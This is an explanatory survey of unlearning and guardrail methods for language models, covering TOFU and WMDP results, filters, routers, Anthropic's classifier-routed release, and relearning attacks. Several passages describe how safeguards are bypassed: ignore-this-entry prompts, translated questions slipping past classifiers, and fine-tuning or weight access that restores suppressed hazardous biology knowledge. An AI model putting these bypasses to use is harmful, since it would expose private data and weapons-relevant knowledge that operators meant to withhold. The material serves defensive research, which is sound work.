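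$F$ contains the pairs in which the question asks for the marked information, and $R$ contains the others.

After training, Llama-2-7B correctly answered "forgot" to 85% of the held-out questions about real authors that called for it, and correctly answered 80% of the rest. On general-knowledge questions, which weren't in its training data, the figures were 92.3% and 42.7%. Mistral-7B, another open model, scored 46.2% and 74.4% on the same questions. So the models had learned to obey the markers to some extent on new subjects, but not reliably. Scores on most standard tests changed little.

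Takashiro and colleagues counted only the exact answer "forgot" as a success. In-context unlearning inevitably scored zero on this measure, because its prompts encourage a different answer from the dataset.

To see what happened inside the models, they used the logit lens. This technique takes the activations of an intermediate layer and passes them through the model's final output step, as if the later layers didn't exist:

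$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\,W_u\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, LN rescales it, and $W_u$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into logits. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens showed "Paris" near the end of the prompt whichever word was between the markers. "Forgot" scored higher than "Paris" only in the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

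Their second measurement, the number of layers in which the correct answer was the most probable token, supports this less strongly. For the most balanced version of Llama-2-7B, the average was 0.03 for questions about authors and 0.14 for general knowledge. By their formula, these are numbers of layers out of 32, so the correct answer was rarely the most probable token. The same weights still produce "Paris" when "Japan" is between the markers, which is enough to show that the model hasn't forgotten anything.

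Takashiro and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to models available only through an API, because a customer can't add markers or change the training. A customer might get around this with a hosted fine-tuning service, because the loss above is the ordinary training loss on prompts and answers, and a rare string of ordinary characters could serve as the marker. Takashiro and colleagues didn't test this, and few services now offer fine-tuning of a current model.

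### Who controls the added text

| Method | Who normally controls the text | Could an end user run it? | What the operator has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with changed answers | Deployer or model owner | In their own conversations, if they have suitable examples | Every deleted example |
| Plain instruction | Deployer or model owner | In their own conversations | The name of the topic |
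| Retrieved entries | Whoever runs the document store | Only if the product lets them add documents | The record, or a description of the topic |
| Refusal rules | Whoever runs the software around the model | They could paste in a rule, but without the search and the override | Rules and cluster centres |
| Trained forget instruction | The owner or an open-weight holder trains the model, then whoever writes the prompt | Only on a model with this training | The word or fact between the markers |

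With any of these methods, a user who queries the model without the added text can still get the original information. Wang and colleagues assume that users can't bypass the retrieval system and reach the model directly, which a deployer can ensure only within its own product.

Training the forget instruction changes the weights for everybody, but it only teaches the model to respond to the markers. Any markers that Ingrid adds to her own chat are missing from a stranger's. Takashiro and colleagues had a different use in mind, in which a company's software would add the markers to outside users' prompts to withhold confidential information that its employees can see.

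The markers would help the accountant with the outdated tax threshold less than a plain instruction would, because her only answer from the model would be that it forgot the old figure.

### Storing what the model should forget

An operator that uses these methods may have to keep the information it was asked to delete. Wang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues before them, raise this objection to in-context unlearning, which puts every deleted example into every prompt. A deployer that reaches the model through an API therefore sends the examples to another company with every query. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge a further risk, since other researchers have reconstructed parts of prompts from a model's outputs, but they leave open whether an attacker could do this to their own method.

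Wang and colleagues' method has the same weakness when it hides a particular record. Their sample entry contains an invented person's name, street address and email, followed by an instruction to keep them secret. An entry for Ingrid would contain the details she wanted the company to delete, and the software would give it to the model whenever a stranger asked about her. Knowing an entry's text also helps users get around it. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the method's success rate fell to about 21% when users who knew the entire text told the model to ignore it, compared with more than 80% when users tried this without knowing any of the text.

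Pan and Wang respond by discarding the examples once the system has written its rules. They state that nobody can recover the examples from the rules and cluster centres. This is more plausible for large clusters than for small ones, because the centre of a cluster with one example is that example's embedding. They tried up to 40 clusters in their tests on TOFU, where the smallest request had only 40 questions.

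The operator can keep a single fact out of the prompt by describing the question instead of the answer. A rule against telling anyone where Ingrid Solberg lives can omit her address, but it has to include her name. The company would therefore keep a record that she exists and wants something kept private, and anyone who extracted the prompt would learn that too.

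## Filters and routers placed around the model

A deployer can also leave the prompt unchanged and filter the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter checks the user's question before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. When a filter detects forbidden content, the software can refuse, correct the answer or pass the question to a different model. A router is software that chooses between models.

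An input filter for the name "Ingrid Solberg" would stop a stranger who asks where she lives, but it would miss the question "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" An output filter for the address could miss the answer too, because the model can reply with just "Ingrid Solberg". If the company blocks every answer that contains her name, as some consumer chatbots have done with particular names, the chatbot can't discuss any other Ingrid Solberg. An output filter also has to check an answer before the user sees it, so the chatbot can't show text as the model writes it unless the filter checks it piece by piece.

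### Filters tested on TOFU and WMDP

The one-line instruction in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* had no effect on TOFU, so Thaker and colleagues tried four output filters. The simplest blocked any answer that contained a forgotten author's name. Two others prompted either GPT-4 or an ordinary Llama-2-7B to judge whether the answer contained information about any of the listed authors. For the last, they trained a small classifier on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B.

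In each cell below, the first number is the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and the second is the share of other questions it answered correctly.

| Filter | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained for the task | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
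| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |

Name matching did so well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues don't expect it to work in general. GPT-4 also had an advantage, since it invented TOFU's fictional authors. A hospital that used GPT-4 to check answers about patients would have to send those answers to another company. The trained classifier avoids this because it runs on a single graphics card. The untrained Llama-2-7B performed badly with longer lists of names and blocked most of the answers it should have allowed.

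A trained classifier can depend heavily on the wording of its training examples. Pan and Wang trained one to recognise TOFU questions, and on the 10% task it refused every question about forgotten authors and none of the others. When they translated the forgotten-author questions, it refused only 49.2% of them in French and 11.3% in Russian. Their own refusal rules still worked on translated questions, and they attribute this to a multilingual embedding model.

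Output filters don't work on WMDP because each answer is a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to screen the questions instead. It first classified whether a question concerned biology or computing and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it classified the question as unsuitable for the exam, the software prompted the target model to give a random incorrect answer.

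The filter lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 37.4%. MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. RMU lowered the biology and cybersecurity scores much further, to 31.2% and 28.2%, with a slightly smaller loss on MMLU. RMU didn't affect the chemistry score, but the filter lowered it from 45.8% to 35.3%. If the target model always followed the instruction, the biology result means the filter caught only about a quarter of the questions. A similar filter that Pan and Wang ran on Llama-3-8B refused 39.5% of the biology questions and 14.5% of MMLU.

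### Correcting a draft against a list of exclusions

Filters that look for names fail when neither the question nor the answer contains one. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, in which the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. When asked what career the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues, the model gave the right profession and repeated the description, so her name never appeared.

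Their method, CURE, checks a draft of each answer against a list of exclusions, which are the facts to withhold:

1. The target model writes a draft, which the user doesn't see.
2. The software searches the list for the entries that best match the question and the draft. It uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.
3. A corrector reads the question, the draft and the matching entries, and computes one logit for "leak" and another for "no leak".
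4. If the estimated probability of a leak is above a threshold $\tau$, the corrector rewrites the draft without the listed facts. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

The test in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{leak}}-z_{\text{no leak}})}}>\tau$$

where each $z$ is a logit from step 3. Searching with the draft is what catches the question about the Taiwanese author. The words "civil engineer" appear in the draft and in the exclusion, but not in the question.

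On indirect questions for the 10% task, CURE reduced the rate of leaks by 69.2%, compared with 11.2% for ECO and 6.7% for RMU. ECO classifies questions and garbles the suspicious ones before the target model processes them. GPT-4o both wrote the indirect questions and judged whether the answers leaked.

On WMDP, CURE lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 62.45% to 0.08% and hardly changed its MMLU score. A model that had never learned biology would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so CURE doesn't imitate one. The system can score 0.08% only by recognising the right option and avoiding it. Somebody who knows this can rule out whichever option it picks, and may be able to rule out another by rewording the question.

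Kim and colleagues train the corrector once, in two rounds. In the first, they show it drafts with lists that do or don't overlap with them, so that it learns to rewrite only when there is an overlap. The second makes the corrected answer more probable than the original. After that, a new deletion request requires only a new entry in the list. Over 20 successive requests, utility stayed stable with CURE but fell to about 75% of its starting level with RMU. Answers on TOFU took 1.32 times as long with CURE as without it, mainly because of the rewriting.

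A deployer with only API access can't use CURE as published. The corrector consists of 14 million extra weights attached to the target model, so the operator needs access to the model's original weights even though they don't change. The deployer could run the same steps with a separate open model as the corrector, but would probably have to train it. Without training, the framework lowered Zephyr-7B's overall WMDP accuracy only to 32.0%, and more than a quarter of the answers weren't among the options. The deployer would also have to store the list, which contains the facts the chatbot is supposed to withhold.

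### Routing with two small models

Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD), Xie and colleagues' method, sends suspicious questions to a model that never learned the unwanted information. It is fully black-box because the operator needs only text from the target model, but the operator also runs two copies of a small open model on its own hardware. Xie and colleagues used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights.

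One copy of the model, the reference model, stays frozen. The operator trains the other copy, the probe, on the forget set by ordinary training, with a penalty for departing from the reference model on the retain set. The two copies should then respond differently to questions about the forget set and almost identically to everything else. The operator uses the size of the difference to decide which model answers.

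Similar questions make this hard. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tehran on 26 November 1972, and another asks for the full name of an author born in Tehran on 22 September 1976. If only the first author is in the forget set, ordinary training could easily change the probe's response to both. CBD therefore restricts how the probe's weights can move during training. For a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights, the change in the model's output on a set of questions is approximately

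$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^{\top}F\,\Delta w$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which the operator estimates from the model's gradients on those questions. With $F_f$ for the forget set and $F_r$ for the retain set, CBD looks for directions $v$ that satisfy

$$F_f v=\lambda\,(F_r+\mu I)\,v$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mu$ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. $\lambda$ measures how much a step along $v$ changes the output on the forget set relative to how much it changes the output on the retain set. At every training step, CBD keeps only the part of the forget-set gradient that lies along the directions with the largest $\lambda$.

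When a question $x$ arrives, the software computes a score from both copies:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{pro}}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{pro}}\,\|\,p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is a set of token positions, and $p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{pro}}$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the probe give the token at position $t$. If the reference model gives Ingrid's house number a probability of 0.01 and the probe gives it 0.90, that position contributes about 3.0, with all other tokens treated as one alternative. On an unrelated question, the two copies might give the most likely token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, and that position would contribute less than 0.001.

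The operator then picks a threshold $\tau$ using questions whose correct route it knows. If $s(x)>\tau$, the frozen reference model answers; otherwise, the target model does.

Restricting the probe's training made a large difference on the 10% TOFU task, where CBD diverted 93% of questions about forgotten authors and 3% of questions about the others. With an older technique, which is only meant to protect the directions that matter for the retain set, the router diverted 3.33% of the questions about forgotten authors. On the 1% task, where fewer questions about forgotten authors resemble the other questions, the older technique worked nearly as well as CBD.

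Setting up the probe took about three minutes on one graphics card. But like ULD's assistant, the probe has memorised the forget set, so the operator has to protect it.

### CBD compared with changing the weights

Xie and colleagues compared CBD with nine white-box methods, all versions of gradient ascent, NPO or DPO. The table gives a selection, with the TOFU results for the 10% task. The ROUGE scores are for forgotten authors, so a score closer to the retrained model's is better.

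| Method | ROUGE, forgotten authors | TOFU utility | WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 91.85 | 75.37 | 50.95 | 59.01 |
| Retrained model | 39.90 | 73.12 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 29.98 | 9.77 | 30.97 | 33.44 |
| Gradient difference | 41.27 | 54.11 | 38.14 | 47.19 |
| KL minimisation | 37.04 | 45.66 | 26.44 | 28.96 |
| NPO with retain term | 35.59 | 55.93 | 42.39 | 55.97 |
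| DPO with KL penalty | 43.56 | 65.36 | 42.75 | 51.38 |
| CBD | 38.19 | 74.90 | 25.68 | 52.67 |

CBD preserved TOFU utility almost completely because every question below the threshold goes to an unchanged model. Its ROUGE score is close to the retrained model's because TinyLlama never trained on the invented authors and has to guess, as the retrained model does.

The white-box results depend on when training stops. Between 80 and 200 training steps, NPO with a retain term lost more than a third of its ROUGE score on the authors the model was meant to remember, so stopping earlier might have made NPO look better. CBD's scores barely changed with more training.

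The comparison on WMDP also leaves out RMU, which Li and colleagues designed for that benchmark. Their results, which Thaker and colleagues reprint, work out to about 31% over all three fields, with a loss of one point on MMLU. CBD scored lower, at 25.68%, but lost more than six points on MMLU. An owner who cares most about general ability could reasonably prefer RMU.

### What the WMDP score measures

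CBD's score on WMDP depends on how often the router recognises a hazardous question and how badly TinyLlama answers it. The target model would still score 50.95% if asked directly.

Assume that TinyLlama only guesses, and so gets 25% right, and that the diverted questions are of average difficulty. If the router diverts a share $r$ of the hazardous questions, then

$$50.95\,(1-r)+25\,r=25.68$$

which gives $r\approx0.97$. The same calculation for MMLU gives a share of about 0.19. So the router apparently caught nearly every WMDP question but also sent almost a fifth of the general exam to a model that can barely do better than chance. These estimates fit fairly well with the 88.72% routing accuracy that Xie and colleagues report.

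Although the low accuracy is good evidence about the router, it is therefore poor evidence that the system has forgotten anything. If the router diverted every question, the WMDP score would be about the same, and the MMLU score would also be 25%. A stronger replacement model would raise both scores even if the router made the same decisions.

The router's test may also have been easier than actual use. Xie and colleagues prepared the router with 600 samples from the three hazardous fields, then tested it on all 3,668 WMDP questions. If the samples came from those questions, about a sixth of the test repeated material used to prepare the router.

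### When forbidden questions are rare

Benchmarks often have similar numbers of forget and retain questions, whereas a real product receives very few questions about any one person. Suppose a chatbot gets a million queries, 1,000 of them about the forgotten information, and CBD performs as it did on the 10% TOFU task.

| | Diverted | Reach the target model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the forgotten information | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |
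| Unrelated | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |
| Total | 30,900 | 969,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 3% of the diverted queries concern the forgotten information. The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of all queries that concern it, is

$$P(\text{forgotten}\mid\text{diverted})=\frac{0.93\,\pi}{0.93\,\pi+0.03\,(1-\pi)}$$

For Ingrid, 1,000 relevant questions in a million is far too high an estimate. If there were only ten, the router would catch nine of them on average and still divert about 30,000 other questions. In the original example, with 1,000 relevant questions, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09% for half of the diverted questions to be about the forgotten information. Raising the router's threshold would lower that rate, but more questions about the forgotten information would then reach the target model.

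The 3% may be too high for ordinary traffic, because TOFU's other authors closely resemble the forgotten ones, whereas a question about soup looks nothing like a question about Ingrid's address. But the estimate for MMLU suggests that a router for a broad field of knowledge can divert far more than 3% of harmless questions.

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the diverted question. A user who asks for help with a contract and gets an answer from TinyLlama loses most of the value of the product. If the replacement is nearly as good as the target model on harmless questions, the user may hardly notice.

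### Why an owner might choose a filter

A model owner could change the weights, but adding a filter is quicker. Xie and colleagues point out that an edited model often needs validation and approval before the owner can deploy it again, which can make urgent deletion requests hard to meet.

A filter doesn't have to add much delay either. On MMLU, Pan and Wang's two checks took 45 milliseconds per question on average, because few questions were close enough to a stored cluster to need the second check. When the language model read the rules for every question, the average was 139 milliseconds.

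Filters are also easy to undo, since the owner only has to delete an entry. To reverse an edit to the weights, the owner has to either train the model further or restore a copy saved before the edit, which also removes any later edits.

An owner can apply different filters to different customers. Suppose it restricts two subjects but gives some customers access to one or both. Unlearning would require up to four sets of weights, while filters require only one set and two switches in each customer's account.

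### One model released with different safeguards

Anthropic used this approach in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch.

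This is the same basic design as CBD, with a much better replacement model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but Anthropic describes it as highly capable. A user whose harmless question triggers a classifier therefore still gets a useful answer.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad so that it could release the model sooner. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Even so, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts whole sessions and includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it isn't comparable with CBD's 3%.

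The safeguards varied by customer. Approved cybersecurity organisations received Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next release was also a single model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Any customer can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to members of its trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, confirms that the weights are identical and reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

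The system card is also strong evidence that these safeguards suppress knowledge without removing it. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Since Fable 5.1 has the same weights, it must contain the same knowledge, and only the safeguards keep general users from getting that knowledge.

According to the card's summary and introduction, Anthropic also filtered the training data, trained the model to behave in line with a set of stated values, and found that safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Neither section mentions unlearning from the weights. This is one company's account of one pair of releases, so it doesn't show whether other developers edit the weights of their commercial models.

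Safeguards of this kind can also reduce users' privacy. With the June release, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to reduce false positives. It promised not to train new models on this data and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. By September, Anthropic said it had taken steps to address customer complaints, including those about data retention.

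If Anthropic had instead unlearned the hazardous knowledge before release, as Li and colleagues propose, it would have had to either withhold that knowledge from the vetted researchers too or maintain a second set of weights for them.

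## What different adversaries can still recover

Anthropic's classifiers can keep hazardous biology from general users only as long as nobody else has the weights. Someone who stole them could run the model without any classifier. How well an unlearning method protects information therefore depends on what the adversary can do. An adversary might:

1. ask ordinary questions, such as where Ingrid Solberg lives
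2. adapt the questions after a refusal, for example by rewording or translating them
3. train the model further through a hosted fine-tuning service, without receiving the weights
4. hold the weights, after downloading an open model or stealing a closed one
5. compare the model before and after the unlearning

Feng and colleagues give one formula for ordinary questions and another for adapted ones. Let $\Pi$ be the distribution of ordinary questions about the forgotten information and $Q$ the system after unlearning. A score $h(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 measures how clearly the answer $y$ to question $x$ contains that information. The risk from ordinary questions is the average score:

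$$R(Q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\Pi}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

For adapted questions, let $\mathcal A$ be a set of transformations, such as translation into Russian, and write $a\Pi$ for the questions after transformation $a$. The risk is then the average under the most damaging transformation:

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim a\Pi}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

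If a chatbot reveals Ingrid's address in 1% of replies to plain questions, 2% of replies to reworded questions and 30% of replies to questions in Russian, the risk is 0.01 from an adversary who asks only plain questions and 0.30 from one who uses the most effective kind. Even at 1% per attempt, a stranger who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the address at least once, if the attempts are independent.

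The table shows how each kind of method fares. Outcomes marked "Design" follow from how the method works, while those marked "Experiments" could be overturned by a better method or attack.

| Adversary | Prompts, filters and routers | Correcting logits | Training the finished model to forget | Leaving the data out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions | Often hold (experiments) | Mixed results (experiments) | Often holds (experiments) | Holds, apart from guesses (experiments) |
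| Adapts the questions | Hold less well (experiments) | Depends on the wordings the helper model learned (design) | Holds less well (experiments) | Mostly holds, unless the user supplies the information (experiments) |
| Uses hosted fine-tuning | The provider can keep its filter in place (design) | The provider can keep the correction in place (design) | Often fails unless the provider repeats the edit (experiments) | Holds much longer (experiments) |
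| Holds the weights | Fail (design) | Fails (design) | Often fails after brief training (experiments) | Holds much longer (experiments) |
| Compares versions | The old version still answers (design) | The old version still answers (design) | The old version still answers (design) | No earlier version exists, if the owner left the data out from the start (design) |

The last row assumes that the adversary can still reach the old version, which is often true. A stranger with saved answers can also guess that somebody asked for a deletion if a chatbot used to answer questions about Ingrid and now refuses. Someone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly what changed, which may help them reconstruct the deleted data.

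### The argument for guardrails

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* considers only the first adversary. In its threat model, the company that hosts the API applies the unlearning method, and may change the user's question, the model or the answer. The user is "honest but curious", meaning they may ask about deleted information but won't attack the system by crafting special inputs, adapting their questions to earlier answers, or comparing the model with older versions. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that comparing versions may be possible even through an API.

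Thaker and colleagues argue that changing a model's weights hasn't been shown to be more reliable than filtering, though many researchers count only weight changes as real unlearning. Earlier studies recovered information from models fine-tuned to forget it, and studies disagree about how hard filters are to bypass.

Thaker and colleagues also ask who could exploit the information left in the weights. If an owner published a model before Ingrid asked for deletion, later unlearning won't change the copies people already have. They conclude that unlearning for privacy is meaningful only if the owner hasn't released the weights and the adversary has only API access. Such an adversary sees only the model's outputs, and a guardrail could protect those just as effectively as an edit to the weights.

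They limit this argument to privacy. For harmful knowledge, they think an earlier release may matter less, because application developers have their own reasons to adopt the corrected model, such as protecting their users and avoiding liability. That applies to developers who want a safe product, but someone who wants to build a weapon would keep the earlier model.

The argument holds for an honest but curious user, but real users do adapt their questions, and weights can leak. The argument also doesn't cover an owner who plans to publish a model but hasn't yet. If the owner makes the model unlearn Ingrid's address before the first release, no older copy will be in circulation. A guardrail can't help here, because anyone who downloads the model can leave it off. Unlearning could protect her even in an open model, provided it actually removes the address.

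### When the question changes form

Adapted questions weaken guardrails, as translation did with Pan and Wang's trained classifier. Edits to the weights have a similar weakness.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made two open models forget 200 well-known people, then asked for the same facts in different forms. For example, they could test whether a model had forgotten when Stephen King was born by asking directly, leaving a blank in a sentence, or offering several years to choose from. In a fourth form, the model had to spell out its answer one character at a time, so that it used different tokens from those it had learned to avoid. They describe their adversary as "very weak" because it varies only the form of the question and doesn't search for inputs that defeat the model.

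The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lower is better.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Refusal training | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
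| DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |
| ROCR | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Refusal training lowered the probability by 58% on direct questions but by less than 6% on multiple choice. The format explains some of this gap, since even a model without the relevant knowledge must pick a letter. But refusal training also lowered the probability by 48% on direct questions about people whose information the model was supposed to retain. It seems to have trained the model to refuse a type of question more than it removed information about particular people.

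Gradient ascent and NPO transferred better to fill-in-the-blank prompts, probably because the researchers applied them to ordinary text about each person rather than to questions. They worked less well when the answer needed tokens that the training hadn't suppressed, such as the correct option's letter. ROCR, which Ye and colleagues designed, changes one weight matrix so that the model treats one name as another. It did best on all four forms, but the correct option still had a probability of 54%.

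Ren and colleagues describe another example on TOFU, where models edited with gradient ascent may answer a complete question about a forgotten author incorrectly, but answer correctly when the prompt contains only part of the question. The risk from adaptive users is therefore a reason to distrust both guardrails and edits, and gives an owner little reason to prefer edits.

### When harmless training brings a fact back

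An adversary who can train the model is usually more dangerous than one who can only prompt it. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tested its method against both attacks and reports that further training was substantially more effective than prompts at recovering forgotten TOFU answers.

The new training data doesn't have to contain the forgotten information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB, to make a Llama-2-7B model forget ten TOFU authors. They then trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions and answers, either about other facts on the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, or about the full names of different authors. After each round of training, they checked whether the model could again give the forgotten authors' full names.

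With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about different authors' names restored more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on different authors' names restored some of the forgotten names, while training on the other facts restored none. SCRUB hid the names soonest, but further training could restore them all.

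Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the form of the sentences. TOFU's questions about names are all worded much alike, and so are the answers. Unlearning mainly made the model less likely to write the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", and had less effect on the names. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

When Yoon and colleagues equalised the amount of training across datasets, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much of the forgotten Harry Potter material as training on descriptions of the characters did. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that recovery depends on how closely the new data's topic matches the forgotten one, but its datasets differed in size, so the model trained longer on some than on others.

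A company could therefore undo unlearning by accident. If it downloads a model that has unlearned Ingrid's address and trains it on questions and answers about its own customers' addresses, the model might recover Ingrid's address. A fine-tuning provider could reject uploaded files that mention her, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless files with similar sentences are harder to detect.

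Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, none of the forgotten names returned. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its average score on authors it should remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without rewording. The result is promising, but TOFU's facts come from a short round of fine-tuning on very uniform text, and facts learned from many different web pages may be harder to suppress.

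### Repeating the edit after fine-tuning

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on knowledge that a model had acquired in its original training. They suppressed the biology part of WMDP in Zephyr-7B-beta with RMU, ELM and their own method, K-FADE. They then trained each edited model for 200 steps on general text from Wikipedia, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the forget set.

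Further training restored nearly all of the lost WMDP score. Training on general text alone returned the models edited with RMU and ELM to their scores before unlearning. K-FADE resisted general text best but did not withstand training on related papers. It had done very well on TOFU's 10% task, with a forget quality of 0.85, so a good score there does not guarantee that an edit will last.

A fine-tuning provider has a remedy, because it still holds the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_{ft}$ the weights after a customer's fine-tuning. The provider saves the change that unlearning made and adds it again:

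$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{ft}+(\theta_u-\theta_0)$$

This takes only one addition per weight. It lowered the WMDP score again, even in models trained directly on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other two methods. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning makes this step less necessary for its models. Someone who has downloaded a model can skip the step, and McKinney and colleagues state that K-FADE isn't an effective defence against attackers who have the weights.

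### Testing what remains in the weights

A model that gives wrong answers may still contain the right ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a stricter test. The tester splits the forget set into two parts, $T$ and $V$, makes the model unlearn both, trains it again on $T$, and measures how much of $V$ it recovers.

Suppose a model has unlearned the addresses of 40 members of Ingrid's club, and the tester teaches it 20 of them again. If the model then gives the other 20 correctly, they must still have been in the weights, provided that the retaught addresses contain no clue to the others. If Ingrid's husband is among the 20 retaught and Ingrid is not, the model might work out her address from his.

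Recovering $V$ is good evidence that the information remained, but failing to recover it doesn't prove removal, because a different attack might succeed. The tester needs the forget set and the ability to train the model, so neither Ingrid nor a deployer with a text-only API can run the test.

Training on unrelated text can also provide evidence that a model retained knowledge after unlearning. Two hundred steps on general Wikipedia text are unlikely to teach a model much specialised virology, so the recovered scores in McKinney and colleagues' experiment probably reflect knowledge the model had never lost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an earlier study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model edited with RMU. That study concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, and that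 both mostly hide knowledge.

### Edits designed to survive further training

The same survey attributes NPO's fragility to the shape of its loss around the unlearned weights. The loss is low there but rises steeply nearby, so even a small change in the weights can undo the forgetting. One remedy is to train the model to keep forgetting under the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

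Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change to the weights. This prepares the model for modest further training, but an adversary who holds the weights can change them by more than $\rho$.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a technique called update-matched unlearning (UMU) to existing methods. On Llama-3.2-3B, UMU reduced recovery whether the new training data contained forgotten material or only ordinary instructions. Models with UMU also learned an unrelated news task better, which matters to people who download open models to adapt them. But recovery still increased with the share of forgotten material in the training data. The results therefore show that UMU makes the information harder to recover, but not that it removes the information.

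### Leaving the information out of the training data

An owner who hasn't yet trained the model can filter the training data instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether filtering prevents a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

Their filter has two stages. The first looks for words from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and more than 90% of documents pass it without further checks. A small classifier then decides which of the rest to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

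The result was hard to test because choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For a second test, they removed the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their general abilities showed no loss.

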